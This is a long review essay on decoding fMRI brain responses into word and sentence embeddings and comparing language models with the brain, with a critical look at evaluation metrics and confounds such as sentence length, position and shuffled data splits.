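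In the first set, the top row includes pairs such as a sentence about an accordion and one about a butterfly. The middle row includes pairs such as a sentence about an accordion and one about a clarinet, and the bottom row includes pairs such as two sentences about the accordion. All scores were significantly above chance for every participant. This test is harder than leaving out ten words because the model was not trained on any data from people reading these passages, and the scanning took place in separate sessions.

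The absolute scores are probably a little high. The team gave priority to people whose word data had decoded well, so an average person might score lower. Sentences in a passage also differ in length and position, which can help a decoding model in ways that have little to do with meaning.

Success on these tests also doesn't require information about sentence structure. The average of the word vectors is the same for *the dog chased the cat* and *the cat chased the dog*. The team repeated the analysis with skip-thought vectors, which come from a network trained to reconstruct the sentences before and after a given one, and got almost the same results. Either the brain images contain little usable information about structure, or decoding it doesn't improve a model's score on these tests.

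In a more open-ended test, they ranked the whole vocabulary by similarity to each decoded vector and recorded the best rank of any word in the sentence. The median rank accuracy was 0.96 in both sets. Random rankings also scored high, with medians of 0.86 and 0.88, because a sentence offers several chances to get a good rank.

### Comparing the geometry

Pereira and colleagues also tested whether the decoded vectors reproduce the pattern of similarities among the sentences. They made one table by correlating the text vectors of every pair of sentences, and another by correlating each decoded vector with every text vector. If sentences about infections correlate strongly with sentences about bone fractures in the first table, they should also do so in the second. The entries of the two tables correlated at 0.32 for the first set of sentences and 0.39 for the second, averaged across participants.

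This is the closest the study comes to testing for shared geometry, but it falls well short because the regression has already converted the brain data into GloVe's format, and both tables use GloVe vectors. Suppose a decoded vector is half the real vector plus random noise. Its product with any other sentence's vector will then be half the real product, plus noise, so the second table will look like a noisy copy of the first. Any decoding model that recovers part of each vector will get a positive correlation, whatever the distances between the original brain images.

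Representational similarity analysis avoids this problem by comparing distances without fitting a map. *Vision-Language Models Align with Human Neural Representations in Concept Processing* applied it to the same 180 words, using ten models, six of which were trained on both images and text. The researchers averaged the brain distances across all 16 participants to reduce noise. For the sentence format, the best correlation was 0.10 in the brain's language network and 0.09 in its visual network. For the picture format, several models exceeded 0.3 in the language network, and one reached 0.48 in the visual network.

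All of these correlations were significantly above zero, so there is some shared geometry. It is slight for sentences, where a correlation of 0.10 accounts for about 1% of the variation. Noise is probably part of the reason, since participants' responses agreed less with one another for sentences than for pictures.

The higher picture scores also need careful interpretation, because the image-trained models received the same pictures as the participants. When the researchers gave the models only the word, the correlations fell sharply for four of the six. Much of the match for those four apparently came from the content of the pictures. A good match between two systems given the same photograph of a bird is less surprising than a match between their concepts of a bird.

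GloVe did better than the larger text-only models in the language network when participants saw pictures. The researchers suspect this is because Pereira and colleagues used GloVe to choose the words. The dataset may therefore favour GloVe over other embeddings, even in tests that don't use regression.

### Where the informative voxels are

The 5,000 voxels could come from anywhere in the cortex, and they were spread throughout it. The table below divides them among four large networks and the rest of the brain. The default mode network is most active when people are at rest, and some researchers link it to processing meaning. The task-positive network is active during tasks that require attention. The last two columns give the accuracy for sentences from different topics when the team could select voxels only from each part of the brain.

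| Part of the brain | Approximate number of voxels | Share of the 5,000 | Accuracy, first set | Accuracy, second set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole brain | 50,000 | 100% | 81% | 85% |
| Language network | 4,670 | 21% | 75% | 80% |
| Default mode network | 6,490 | 15% | 69% | 73% |
| Task-positive network | 11,630 | 23% | 74% | 77% |
| Visual network | 8,170 | 19% | 65% | 69% |
| Elsewhere | 20,000 | 22% | 73% | 78% |

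The selection picked about 22% of the language network's voxels, compared with 10% to 12% in each of the other networks. The model still did fairly well without the language network. Pereira and colleagues conclude that information about meaning is spread over several networks, and that most of what the model decodes isn't visual.

The second conclusion seems fair for the sentences, since the visual network alone gave the lowest accuracy. The first conclusion depends on what counts as information about meaning. A voxel could enter the 5,000 by predicting just one of the 300 dimensions, so two regions might contribute different information. For example, part of the task-positive network might respond to how much attention a word attracts and still help with decoding, because the vectors of words that attract attention tend to have something in common.

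### What else the vectors contain

*Does the brain represent words?* (Gauthier and Ivanova, 2018) turns this worry into a general objection. Word embeddings contain many kinds of information, including how common a word is, its grammatical behaviour, and category relations such as a robin being a kind of bird. Gauthier and Ivanova argue that Pereira and colleagues, who say they decoded linguistic meaning, could say on the same evidence that they decoded "elements of syntax" or category relations.

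A model could score quite well on the 180 words using grammar alone. Since 128 are nouns and 52 are not, about 41% of all pairs contain one of each. A model that perfectly distinguished nouns from other words and guessed on the remaining pairs would score about 71%. That is higher than the actual scores for sentences and word clouds, and only six points below the score for the averaged images. Real brain data would not separate nouns perfectly, and nouns differ from verbs in meaning as well as grammar. Still, the calculation shows that the overall score is weak evidence for any one explanation. Scoring only pairs of nouns would rule out the possibility that the result comes from separating nouns from other words.

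Gauthier and Ivanova's own demonstration used the first set of 384 sentences. They fitted ridge regressions from the brain images to seven kinds of sentence vector. One was the GloVe average, and the other six came from networks trained for different purposes:

- skip-thought, which learns from neighbouring sentences
- judging whether one sentence follows from another
- identifying how two sentences are connected in a discourse
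- translating English into French
- matching captions to images
- classifying film reviews as positive or negative

They ranked all 384 sentences by similarity to each decoded vector, so guessing would put the correct sentence at about 192nd on average. Every kind of vector except the film-review one beat chance. GloVe, skip-thought and the networks for judging inference and discourse did best, with no significant differences among the four. The best average rank was around 100.

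The decoding results probably arise because networks trained for different tasks end up with overlapping information. Gauthier and Ivanova checked this by predicting each network's vectors from the others', and found that the four best were fairly predictable from one another. Brain images that contain some of this common information will allow all four to be decoded, so decoding a translation network's vectors does not show that participants were silently translating the sentences into French.

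The brain images and the vectors do share some information, and this objection does little to weaken that claim. The failure of the film-review vectors suggests that the test isn't so easy that any vectors would pass. The objection is much more serious for claims about which information is shared, or that the brain uses it in the way a particular model does. Gauthier and Ivanova go further and argue that calling a brain pattern a "semantic representation" means little without an account of what produces the pattern and what uses it.

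They suggest three remedies. The first is to test models that commit to a specific task and mechanism. They cite a model of early visual cortex built from filters for edges at various positions and angles. Neuroscientists already had reason to think early visual cortex computes such filters, so the model's accurate predictions of brain responses supported a claim about how the brain processes images. The second remedy is to split the features of a text into groups, such as visual, grammatical and semantic, and test each group separately. The third is to use encoding models, which, unlike decoding models, measure how much of a region's response each group of features explains.

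Splitting the features is probably the most practical of these for word experiments. It won't always give a clear answer, because a word's meaning, grammar and frequency are correlated in real language.

### Training on one format and testing on another

Some alternatives can be tested by changing the stimulus while keeping the concept. If the model relies on what the pictures look like, it should fail on sentences. Oota, Arora and colleagues (2022), in *Cross-view Brain Decoding*, tried this with 11 of the original participants. They trained on 170 words in one format and tested on the 10 left-out words in each of the three formats, so both the concepts and, in most cases, the format were new. These are the pairwise accuracies with GloVe vectors:

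| Format used for training | Tested on pictures | Tested on sentences | Tested on word clouds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures | 74% | 65% | 62% |
| Sentences | 71% | 69% | 67% |
| Word clouds | 66% | 67% | 61% |

The average score fell only slightly, from 68% to 66%, when models were tested on a different format from the one they were trained on. A model trained on sentences scored 71% on pictures, close to the 74% of a model trained on pictures. The sentence-trained model also did better on word clouds than the model trained on them, probably because the word-cloud responses are noisier and so make poor training data.

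The models trained on pictures did rely heavily on vision, with about 54% of their 5,000 voxels in the visual network, compared with 16% for those trained on sentences. This may be why models trained on pictures did worse on sentences than models trained on sentences did on pictures. Oota and colleagues caution that the informative voxels were concentrated in sensory areas and were no more common in the left hemisphere, where researchers often find responses to meaning. They think the model may depend on fairly concrete information specific to each kind of input.

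Word length is also a confound, because the target word was printed on the screen in all three formats. Long words tend to be rarer and more abstract, and GloVe vectors reflect both properties, so a brain response to the length of *argumentatively* or *dog* could carry over from one format to another and help with decoding. Word length probably doesn't explain all of the transfer, but this design can't rule out a contribution. *Multilingual Brain Decoding Reveals Shared Cortical Semantic Geometry* (2026) avoids this problem by decoding across listeners of English, Chinese and French.

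Ryskina, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *Language models align with brain regions that represent concepts across modalities*, looked for the parts of the brain that respond to a concept in the same way in every format. For each voxel, they made three lists of its average responses to the 180 concepts, one list per format. The voxel's semantic consistency is the average correlation between the lists:

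C = ⅓ [r(sentences, pictures) + r(sentences, word clouds) + r(word clouds, pictures)]

A voxel that responds strongly to *bird* and weakly to *art* in all three formats has a high C. The team looked for voxels that were more consistent than chance in two separate halves of the data. These voxels clustered in three regions of the left hemisphere: one in the upper temporal lobe, one in the lower frontal lobe and one on the underside of the temporal lobe. Each region has between 646 and 975 voxels, but in most participants only about 10 to 20 passed the test.

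The researchers then fitted encoding models from 15 language models, some also trained on images, and compared 360 brain areas. The encoding models predicted areas with more consistent voxels better, with a correlation between consistency and prediction accuracy of 0.79 for sentences and 0.74 for word clouds. The correlation was only 0.17 for pictures, because the models predicted some visual areas well even though those areas did not respond consistently to concepts.

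Part of this relationship must come from noise, since a voxel with a very noisy response can't be consistent or predictable. Dividing each area's score by an estimate of its noise ceiling lowered the correlations to 0.46 for sentences, 0.63 for word clouds and 0.02 for pictures. The results for sentences and word clouds therefore still support the finding, but those for pictures don't.

The region on the underside of the temporal lobe is the most interesting because it responds no more to sentences than to strings of made-up words. Within it, more consistent voxels were still more predictable, but how selectively they responded to language made no difference. Ryskina and colleagues take this as a sign that language models capture concepts as well as language. The result is suggestive, but the printed word is a problem here too, because the region lies next to one that responds to written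 words. The training data could also include other sentences or pictures for the same concept as a test item, so the encoding scores are not evidence about held-out concepts.

### Predicting responses to pictures without words

In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used brain data from three people who saw only pictures, with no printed words. The data came from THINGS, a large collection of object images, and the participants viewed 8,740 pictures of 720 kinds of object over 12 sessions. The language model, LLaMA3-70B, had learned only from text.

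To get a vector for each concept, the team gave the model 24 examples of a description followed by an arrow and the word it describes. They then added a new description, such as "Earth's natural satellite", and recorded the model's activations at the final arrow, just before it would produce a word. Using descriptions avoids the ambiguity of words like *bat*. The model produced the right word 89% of the time, so the activations usually contained enough information to identify the concept.

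The researchers averaged each person's responses to about 12 pictures per concept, fitted a ridge regression for every voxel, and tested it on concepts that were not in the training data. The vectors predicted responses across much of the visual cortex, most strongly in areas that respond most to particular categories, such as faces, bodies and places. Compared with the transfer between formats, this is stronger evidence that the shared information concerns the objects and not the words on the screen, though participants may still have named some objects in their heads.

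The team also measured how much variance these vectors explain that other vectors do not, which is close to what Gauthier and Ivanova recommended. Suppose one set of vectors explains 20% of a voxel's variance, another explains 15%, and the two together explain 25%. Then 10% is unique to the first set, 5% is unique to the second, and the two share 10%. In the team's comparison, the LLaMA vectors explained considerably more than FastText, a set of static embeddings, which explained little that LLaMA did not.

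The LLaMA vectors overlapped much more with 66 dimensions derived from 4.1 million human judgments about which of three objects is the odd one out. Most of the overlap was in higher visual areas. The human dimensions explained more in early visual areas. The largest gaps in the LLaMA vectors were in colour, followed by texture and shape, which makes sense because people rarely write down exactly what a thing looks like.

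The vectors did, however, predict some activity in V1, the first area of the cortex to receive visual input. V1 responds mainly to local features such as edges and contrast, and few neuroscientists would say it represents concepts such as "hammer". The vectors probably predict its activity because pictures of similar things look alike. Hammers and screwdrivers are both long and thin, so vectors that place them together help predict a response to long, thin shapes. The same could be true of some activity in higher visual areas, where it is harder to tell whether a response is to a kind of object or to how such objects usually look.

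## Naming the exact concept

Most of the decoding scores so far come from tests with two options, but to name the word a person is thinking of, a decoding model has to pick it from a whole vocabulary.

If a decoded vector is closer to the right word than to a wrong one 77% of the time, then on average about 230 out of 1,000 wrong words will be closer than the right word, which will rank about 231st. For an average rank of tenth, the right word would have to be closer than 99.1% of the wrong words.

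The right word sometimes ranks well above its average position. If the similarity scores of right and wrong words follow bell curves with the same spread, a model with 77% pairwise accuracy would rank the right word first among 1,000 candidates about 2% of the time and in the top ten about 10% of the time, compared with 0.1% and 1% by chance. Such a model clearly has some information about the word, but its first guess would almost always be wrong.

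Some recent work therefore also reports top-k retrieval. *Towards semantic reconstruction of individual words from fnirs using clip loss* (2026), which measures blood oxygen by shining light through the scalp, adds it because the pairwise score "only discriminates within a held-out pair". It leaves out the top-1 score, which would count a synonym as an error. *Cephalonauts One* (2026) uses fMRI recordings of people listening to podcasts, and tests whether its decoding model ranks the right piece of audio in the top ten of about 2,000 from a session not used in training. Chance is 0.5%.

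### Rescoring the 180-concept decoder

Minnema and Herbelot (2019), in *From brain space to distributional space*, rebuilt the decoding model of Pereira and colleagues with the same brain data and scored it in six ways. They considered two of these, pairwise and rank accuracy, too limited. A decoded vector for *cat* can be closer to the real vector for *cat* than to the one for *truck* and still be far from both. One good match is also enough to make a pair correct, so pairwise accuracy could still be 100% if the decoded vector for *dog* were hopeless and all the others were good.

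They added four measures:

- the cosine similarity between each decoded vector and the real one, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular
- R², the share of variance in the embedding values that the predictions explain, which is negative if always guessing the average would give smaller errors
- neighbour overlap, which takes a word's ten nearest neighbours among the decoded vectors and its ten nearest among the real ones, and divides the number of words on both lists by the number on either
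- representational similarity analysis (RSA) between the decoded vectors and the real ones

The table gives their results. All rows except the last are averages over individual participants.

| Decoding model | Pairwise | Rank | Cosine | R² | Neighbour overlap | RSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random vectors | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.05 | −3.19 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Ridge regression | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.09 | −0.46 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
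| Ridge, with sentence data added | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.11 | −0.25 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Ridge, with each format as a separate example | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.10 | −0.24 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Ridge, with similar words added | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.10 | −0.26 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Perceptron | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.05 | −41.89 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Convolutional network | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.04 | −1.02 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Ridge, predictions averaged across participants | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.22 | −0.06 | 0.11 | 0.25 |

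Ridge regression came close to the original pairwise and rank scores but did badly on all the other measures. A neighbour overlap of 0.05 means only about one of a word's ten nearest neighbours was right, and random vectors do nearly as well.

The negative R² looks worse than it is because it partly reflects predictions that are too large. Shrinking them all towards the average would make R² positive on any dimension where predicted and real values correlate. The low neighbour overlap is a more serious problem because rescaling every vector by the same factor wouldn't change it.

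To improve the results, Minnema and Herbelot tried a perceptron, a simple linear network that learns all the embedding dimensions together instead of separately, and a convolutional network, which can use the positions of voxels in the brain. Both did worse than ridge regression. Extra training data helped a little, whether they took it from sentences, treated the three formats as separate examples, or paired each brain image with the vectors of six similar words (such as *puppy* and *pet* for *dog*).

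Averaging the vectors decoded from different participants helped far more, raising pairwise accuracy to 93%. This suggests that much of the error was noise that differed from person to person. Even then, the right word ranked about 17th of 180 on average, and only about two of its ten nearest neighbours were right.

Minnema and Herbelot suspect that 180 words are too few to learn a precise map. They also point out that the words are fairly far apart, which makes the neighbour test somewhat arbitrary. The correct neighbours of *dog* in this list include *pig*, *toy* and *bear*, and a model that chose *fish*, *play* and *bird* would be about as sensible. The low overlap is therefore partly due to the word list. But the results show that a model can reach a pairwise accuracy above 90% and still get most of the local geometry wrong.

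### A survey and a stricter test

Karamolegkou and colleagues surveyed over 30 studies that mapped between brain recordings and language models, covering ten datasets and eight measures, and called the evidence "ambiguous". Pairwise and rank accuracy were typically 0.7 to 0.8. Telling long words from short ones would be enough to reach 75% pairwise accuracy, so these scores might reflect little about meaning. The researchers recommended prioritizing stricter tests, including top-k retrieval, which they call precision@k. They found grounds for "cautious optimism" in reports that larger and better language models match brain data more closely.

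Retrieval scores can also mislead when a language model contributes to the predictions. The survey describes a test by Zou and colleagues in which a model had to fill in a missing word from its context and a brain image. It got about 30% exactly right, only about 3 percentage points more than a language model without the brain image. *The Capacity of Thought* (2026) tested fMRIFlamingo, a system that produces text directly from fMRI. On a new story, it matched the exact words about as often with all-zero brain input as with real fMRI data.

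Later in 2023, the survey's three authors and others applied the stricter measure in *Structural Similarities Between Language Models and Neural Response Measurements* (Li, Karamolegkou and colleagues, 2023). They used recordings of eight people reading from a Harry Potter book and 19 people listening to stories. They took word vectors from 14 language models in the BERT, GPT-2 and OPT families, with 4.4 million to 30 billion parameters. They averaged each word's vector over the sentences in which it appeared in the story.

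They compared brains and models by ridge regression, by RSA and by Procrustes analysis, which looks for the rotation that best lines up two sets of points. If X holds the brain data and Z the model's vectors, with one column per word, the task is to find the R that minimises

‖RX − Z‖, subject to R′R = I

The condition lets R rotate or reflect the points but not stretch or squash them. The solution is R = UV′, where UΣV′ is the singular value decomposition of ZX′. Where the two spaces had different numbers of dimensions, the team first reduced the larger one. Rotation and reflection leave all distances unchanged, so the fit can only be good if the two sets of points already have similar shapes. A good Procrustes score is therefore better evidence of shared geometry than a good ridge score.

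The Harry Potter text has 1,291 different words. With the best models, the right word was in the top ten slightly more than 20% of the time, compared with 0.8% by chance and 6.4% for fastText. It was in the top 30 more than 40% of the time. Scores rose with model size, and deeper layers did better than shallow ones. Under the bell-curve assumption, a top-ten score of 20% here corresponds to a pairwise accuracy of about 87%. So this was a clear advance on the results judged inadequate in the survey.

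### The argument about understanding

Li and colleagues' results suggest a reply to the common objection that a language model can't understand words because it learns only how they relate to other words. The models were trained only on text, while the readers had also seen owls and ridden on trains. Yet a rotation fitted to about 950 examples mapped the readers' brain responses to new words to roughly the right place among the models' vectors, and the match was better for larger models. If a representation gets some of its meaning from its position among other representations, the models appear to have some of the meaning that words have for people.

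Li and colleagues conclude that large language models develop "human-like representations", and suggest that such similarities may help ground the models' words in the world. They also answer an objection that the mathematician Max Newman made to Bertrand Russell in 1928, that it is trivial to claim only that some relation gives two collections the same structure. Ten spoons can have the same structure as ten planets if we are free to invent the relation between the spoons.

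Li and colleagues answer the charge of triviality by saying that they used the same relation in both systems, which items are nearest to each other, rather than inventing one to fit the result. This answers the charge, because the two systems could have failed to match. But Li and colleagues also say that a structural similarity can ground content if the distances "do work for the system", and their experiment doesn't test whether they do. Researchers compute the distances between voxel patterns, but the brain might not use them. The match could also come from something that affects both systems but has little to do with meaning, such as word length.

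### Held-out words and neighbouring moments

The argument relies on the map not having been trained on the tested words. Li and colleagues used four-fold cross-validation that separated the words by type, so if *owl* was in the test set, no occurrence of *owl* should have been in training. This is the right precaution, and they describe testing the rotation on held-out data. Their account of ridge regression is less clear, because they describe cross-validation but also say they used "the whole point pairs" to assess the regression.

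A different kind of leak could affect all the retrieval scores. A scanner takes an image every couple of seconds, and a person reads several words in that time. To get a brain image for each word, the team averaged the images from the seconds before and after it, using Gaussian weights that are largest for the nearest images. Words close together in the story therefore have very similar brain images, and the slow blood response makes them even more similar.

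Suppose *owl* and *letter* each appear only once, in the same sentence, and *owl* is in the training set while *letter* is in the test set. Their brain images are almost the same, so the map will send the image for *letter* near the vector for *owl*. The real vector for *letter* may well be nearby too, because the language model computed both vectors from the same sentence. The test would then count *letter* as a success even if the brain image contained no information about letters. Averaging over sentences only partly prevents this, because most words in a text of this size occur only a few times.

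This might help explain why contextual vectors did so much better than fastText's static ones, and perhaps why deeper layers did better, if they blend in more of the sentence. It's less obvious why it would favour larger models. A cleaner test would hold out whole stretches of the story, leave a gap on either side, and remove from training every word that occurs in the held-out stretches.

Li and colleagues also count decoding as correct if the right word ranks in the top ten, reasoning that a word's nearest neighbours tend to be synonyms or other forms of it. Few words have ten of these in a vocabulary of 1,291, so some of the successes probably involve only loosely related words. The largest model in the study is from 2022 and is far less capable than current ones, so the scores are now mostly of historical interest. Newer models would still have the same problem with the split.

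### Concepts unlike any in training

A word can be new to a decoding model and still closely resemble its training words. In *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity*, Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues (2024) examined what happens when test items don't resemble the training items, using systems that turn brain activity into pictures. In these systems, a regression converts the fMRI response into vectors from CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, and an image generator produces a picture from those vectors. Their developers had tested them on the Natural Scenes Dataset, whose pictures fall into about 40 clusters, such as giraffes, airplanes and tennis, and the test pictures came from the same clusters as the training pictures.

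Shirakawa and colleagues removed one cluster at a time from training. For example, they trained the regression without any skiing pictures, decoded responses to skiing pictures, and checked which cluster's average vector was closest to the result. Accuracy was often 0%, compared with 2.5% expected by chance. The decoded vectors had moved towards clusters in the training data. Yet pairwise accuracy on these predictions was often above chance. So the 70% that Mitchell and colleagues scored on pairs of nouns from categories absent in training does not show that their model could have named the categories.

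The failure follows partly from how ridge regression works. With the same penalty for every embedding dimension, the vector predicted from a new brain image x is

ŷ = m₁y₁ + m₂y₂ + … + mₙyₙ, where m = X(X′X + λI)⁻¹x

Here y₁ to yₙ are the vectors of the n training words. The brain image affects only the weights m, so every prediction is a mixture of training vectors. If all the training vectors are zero on some dimension, every prediction will be too, whatever the person is thinking about. Shirakawa and colleagues call this "output dimension collapse".

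Word decoding has the same limitation. With 170 training words and 300 dimensions, the predictions can vary along at most 170 independent directions. Pereira and colleagues chose a separate penalty for each dimension. This loosens the restriction because the weights can then differ between dimensions, but the decoder still has only 170 words to learn from.

Otsuka, Nagano and Kamitani (2025), in *Overcoming Output Dimension Collapse*, measured how much this restriction matters for pictures. For each test picture, they found the best possible mixture of 1,200 training vectors, which requires no brain data, and compared its error with the actual prediction's error. For natural images in new categories, the best mixture's squared error was 70% of the actual error. Most of the error was therefore unavoidable for this kind of regression, even with a better scanner. Choosing different voxels for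 each dimension removes the restriction but improved predictions only modestly.

In simulations by Shirakawa and colleagues, the number of training clusters needed to identify a new one grew only in proportion to the number of dimensions, and the clusters did not have to fill the whole space. Choosing words from 180 clusters across the vocabulary, as Pereira and colleagues did, is therefore a much better start than showing thousands of pictures from 40 clusters.

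Image generators can hide a decoding failure. When Shirakawa and colleagues shuffled the brain data, generated five pictures and kept the one most like the target, they still got convincing results. *Seeing Without Seeing* (2026) explains that as the brain data contribute less, the output becomes a typical picture of the category the system has inferred. An identification test with many candidates exposes the failure. *Phantom Evidence* (2026) estimates that with 100 candidates, a genuine reconstruction might be identified about 90% of the time, while the rate for a spurious one would fall towards 1% if the task is hard enough.

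### Training a map to tell items apart

Ridge regression tries to make each predicted vector close to the right one, and ignores whether it is even closer to a wrong one. Ciferri, Ferrante and Toschi (2026), in *Retrieval-Based Brain Decoding by Alignment, not Complexity*, kept the map linear but trained it with a contrastive loss, which rewards it for telling items apart. For item i in a batch, the loss is

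−log [exp(Sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(Sᵢⱼ/τ)]

where Sᵢⱼ is the cosine similarity between the vector predicted for item i and the real vector of item j, and τ controls how heavily the closest rivals count. The loss is small when the prediction is much more similar to its own vector than to any other in the batch.

They tested the method on people looking at pictures, listening to stories and listening to music. These are the top-1 scores:

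| Test items | Chance | Ridge regression | Linear, contrastive | Non-linear, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 980 pictures | 0.1% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 20.9% |
| 250 story sentences | 0.4% | 29.1% | 42.0% | 38.2% |
| 60 music clips | 1.7% | 22.7% | 33.1% | 25.4% |

The linear contrastive map did best every time, although ridge regression had the smaller squared error. Some of the gain came from combining participants, since the contrastive model learned to align their brain data in a common space. When the researchers trained it on each person separately, it scored 18.8%, 37.2% and 27.4%, still better than ridge regression.

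Poor retrieval with ridge regression therefore doesn't mean the information is missing or that a linear map can't extract it. Ciferri and colleagues connect their result to the theory that the brain represents concepts as vectors whose angles carry meaning. The evidence for that theory is weaker, because training a map on an objective close to the test score should improve the score whatever format the brain uses.

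The scores also depend heavily on the list of candidates. For the pictures in the table, which come from the Natural Scenes Dataset, ridge regression found the right one among other test pictures 15.8% of the time. When Shirakawa and colleagues used 8,859 training pictures from the same dataset as the other candidates, also with CLIP vectors, the score was close to zero. The 250 sentences behind the 42% score all come from one story. They differ in length and in when they occur as well as in meaning, and any of these differences might help a decoding model pick out the right one.

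## Sentence length, position and timing as rival explanations

When people read or hear sentences in order, each sentence's position and length affect the fMRI response. Language models' vectors also reflect both, so a regression can use them, as well as meaning, to predict the response. Some well-known results depend heavily on position and length, though most of those results come from passages and stories rather than experiments with single concepts.

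### How drift gets into the test set

fMRI responses wander. People get drowsy and perk up again, their breathing changes, and they shift slightly in the scanner. Together with the slow blood response, this makes brain images taken a few seconds apart resemble each other whatever the person is reading. Statisticians call this temporal autocorrelation.

Suppose a volunteer is unusually alert while reading four sentences about accordions, and one voxel stays 0.5 above its average throughout. If the researchers use shuffled splits, which assign sentences to training and test sets at random, they may train on the first, third and fourth sentences and test on the second. If a feature marks the four sentences as belonging together, the regression can learn to add 0.5 when that feature is present, and so predict the response to the second sentence well. A language model's vectors contain such features,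 because the four sentences share a topic and because researchers usually feed the model the earlier sentences of a passage along with the current one.

Contiguous splits avoid this by holding out whole passages, stories or scanner runs. The training data then include nothing from the half minute when the volunteer was alert, so the regression can't predict the extra 0.5.

### A feature set without any words

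Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, measured how much this matters for the passages that Pereira and colleagues had used to test their decoding model. In 2021, Schrimpf and colleagues had used shuffled splits to compare 43 models on brain responses to the same passages and on two other datasets. GPT2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter language model, did best, and on one dataset it explained all the variance that the noise ceiling allowed. Schrimpf and colleagues took this as evidence that predicting upcoming words shapes how the brain understands language.

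Feghhi and colleagues built features with no linguistic content, based only on which passage a sentence belongs to and its position there. They started with a table that gives each sentence its own row and column, with a 1 where the two meet and 0s elsewhere. They then blurred each 1 into the columns of neighbouring sentences in the same passage, using a bell curve that falls to about 90% of its peak one sentence away and 39% three sentences away. As a result, nearby sentences in a passage have similar values, with no overlap between passages.

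With shuffled splits, these features predicted brain responses better than GPT2-XL did. They also accounted for 82% of the variance that GPT2-XL explained in the set of 384 sentences and 63% in the set of 243.

This happened even though a filter had already removed drifts slower than about 200 seconds. Faster drift remained, and it could still affect a whole passage of four sentences, which takes about half a minute. Each response was averaged over three readings, but this helps only partly. The order of the passages changed between readings, while the sentences within a passage stayed together and shared whatever drift there was each time.

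Feghhi and colleagues acknowledge that the wordless features don't isolate drift. Sentences from one passage also resemble each other in meaning, so some of the variance these features explain may reflect the passage's topic, such as accordions. Shuffled splits can't separate the two explanations, which makes the resulting scores very hard to interpret.

The choice of split also changed which layers of GPT2-XL looked most brain-like. The early and late layers scored highest with shuffled splits, and the middle layers scored highest with contiguous ones. Across the 48 layers, the two sets of scores correlated at −0.93 for the larger set of sentences and −0.76 for the smaller. Shuffling therefore changed the ranking of the layers rather than raising every score equally, and a researcher who used shuffled splits to find the most brain-like layer would probably have picked one of the worst as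 measured with contiguous splits.

### What simpler features can explain

GPT2-XL still predicted some brain activity with whole passages held out. Feghhi and colleagues tried to match its performance with simpler features, starting with each sentence's length in words and its position in the passage. They then added static word vectors, vectors for particular word senses (*mouse* the animal or the device) and a representation of sentence structure. They made the structure representation by averaging GPT2-XL's vectors over 100 sentences with the same structure but different content words.

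| Features | Variance explained, 384 sentences | Variance explained, 243 sentences |
|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL alone | 3.2% | 3.7% |
| Length and position | 1.3% | 3.1% |
| Static word vectors added | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Word senses added | 2.6% | 4.0% |
| Sentence structure added | 2.7% | 4.3% |
| GPT2-XL added | 3.2% | 4.5% |

Each row gives the best combination that includes the feature added in that row. The figures are all small, partly because they are averaged over noisy voxels and not adjusted for the noise ceiling. On the smaller set, length, position and static vectors together did better than GPT2-XL.

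Similar totals don't show that two sets of features explain the same variance. To check this, the researchers computed the share of GPT2-XL's explained variance that the simpler features also explain:

Ω = 1 − (R²_both − R²_simple) / R²_GPT2-XL

If GPT2-XL explains 4% of the variance, simpler features explain 3%, and both together explain 4.5%, then GPT2-XL adds 1.5 points. That is 37.5% of its own 4%, and Ω is the remaining 62.5%. In the real data, sentence length and position alone gave an Ω of 39% for the larger set and 61% for the smaller. Adding static word vectors raised Ω to 81% and 90%, and adding word senses and sentence structure as well raised it to 90% and 98%. The static vectors in the table came from another language model, but ordinary GloVe vectors did about as well. So most of GPT2-XL's fit to these passages required no information about how words combine.

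However, a sentence's position may be a rough guide to its content, if passages tend to say what a thing is before describing its uses. A regression on position would then predict any brain activity that tracks the difference between definitions and uses. The results show that researchers can't use these passages to tell such activity apart from a response to position itself.

### Why a random network predicts brain responses

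Schrimpf and colleagues had also found that untrained language models, with random weights, predict brain activity surprisingly well. This suggested that the transformer, the network design behind GPT2-XL and most other language models, is itself somewhat brain-like.

Feghhi and colleagues offer a more mundane explanation. An untrained GPT2-XL has learned nothing about English, but its vectors still reveal how long a sentence is and where it comes in the passage. One step in each layer turns inputs that average zero into outputs that average slightly more than zero. When researchers add up the vectors of all the words in a sentence, each word therefore adds a small positive amount, and longer sentences get larger totals. GPT2-XL also adds a fixed vector for each place in the text. These vectors are random in an untrained network but the same for every passage, so the vectors for all opening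 sentences have something in common.

Sentence length and position accounted for 98% of the variance that the untrained network explained in the larger set and all of it in the smaller one. After correction for the number of tests, adding the untrained network did not significantly improve predictions for any voxel. The earlier result is therefore not evidence that the transformer's design is brain-like.

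### Forty-five models and three datasets

Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, extended the analysis to all three datasets that Schrimpf and colleagues had used. Besides the passages, these are recordings from electrodes on the brain's surface as five people read 52 sentences, and fMRI from five people listening to eight stories. Hadidi and colleagues tested 45 models, using three ways to combine the vectors of many words into one.

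The wordless features matched or beat GPT2-XL on all three datasets with shuffled splits. With contiguous splits, these features score zero by design because they give different passages nothing in common. GPT2-XL's scores fell but stayed significantly above zero, so it captures something that carries over to new text.

Several conclusions about which models are most brain-like no longer held after the change. Models that read only from left to right, like GPT2-XL, no longer consistently beat models that use context from both sides. Better next-word prediction no longer correlated with a better fit to the brain, except when the comparison included static word vectors, which are poor at both. The ranking of models also differed between datasets.

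Some of these conclusions depended on how researchers condensed a sentence into a single vector. For the passages, they usually took the vector at the final full stop. With this method, left-to-right models were significantly better than bidirectional models in 51% of comparisons. When Hadidi and colleagues instead averaged or added the vectors of all the words, the figure fell below 10%.

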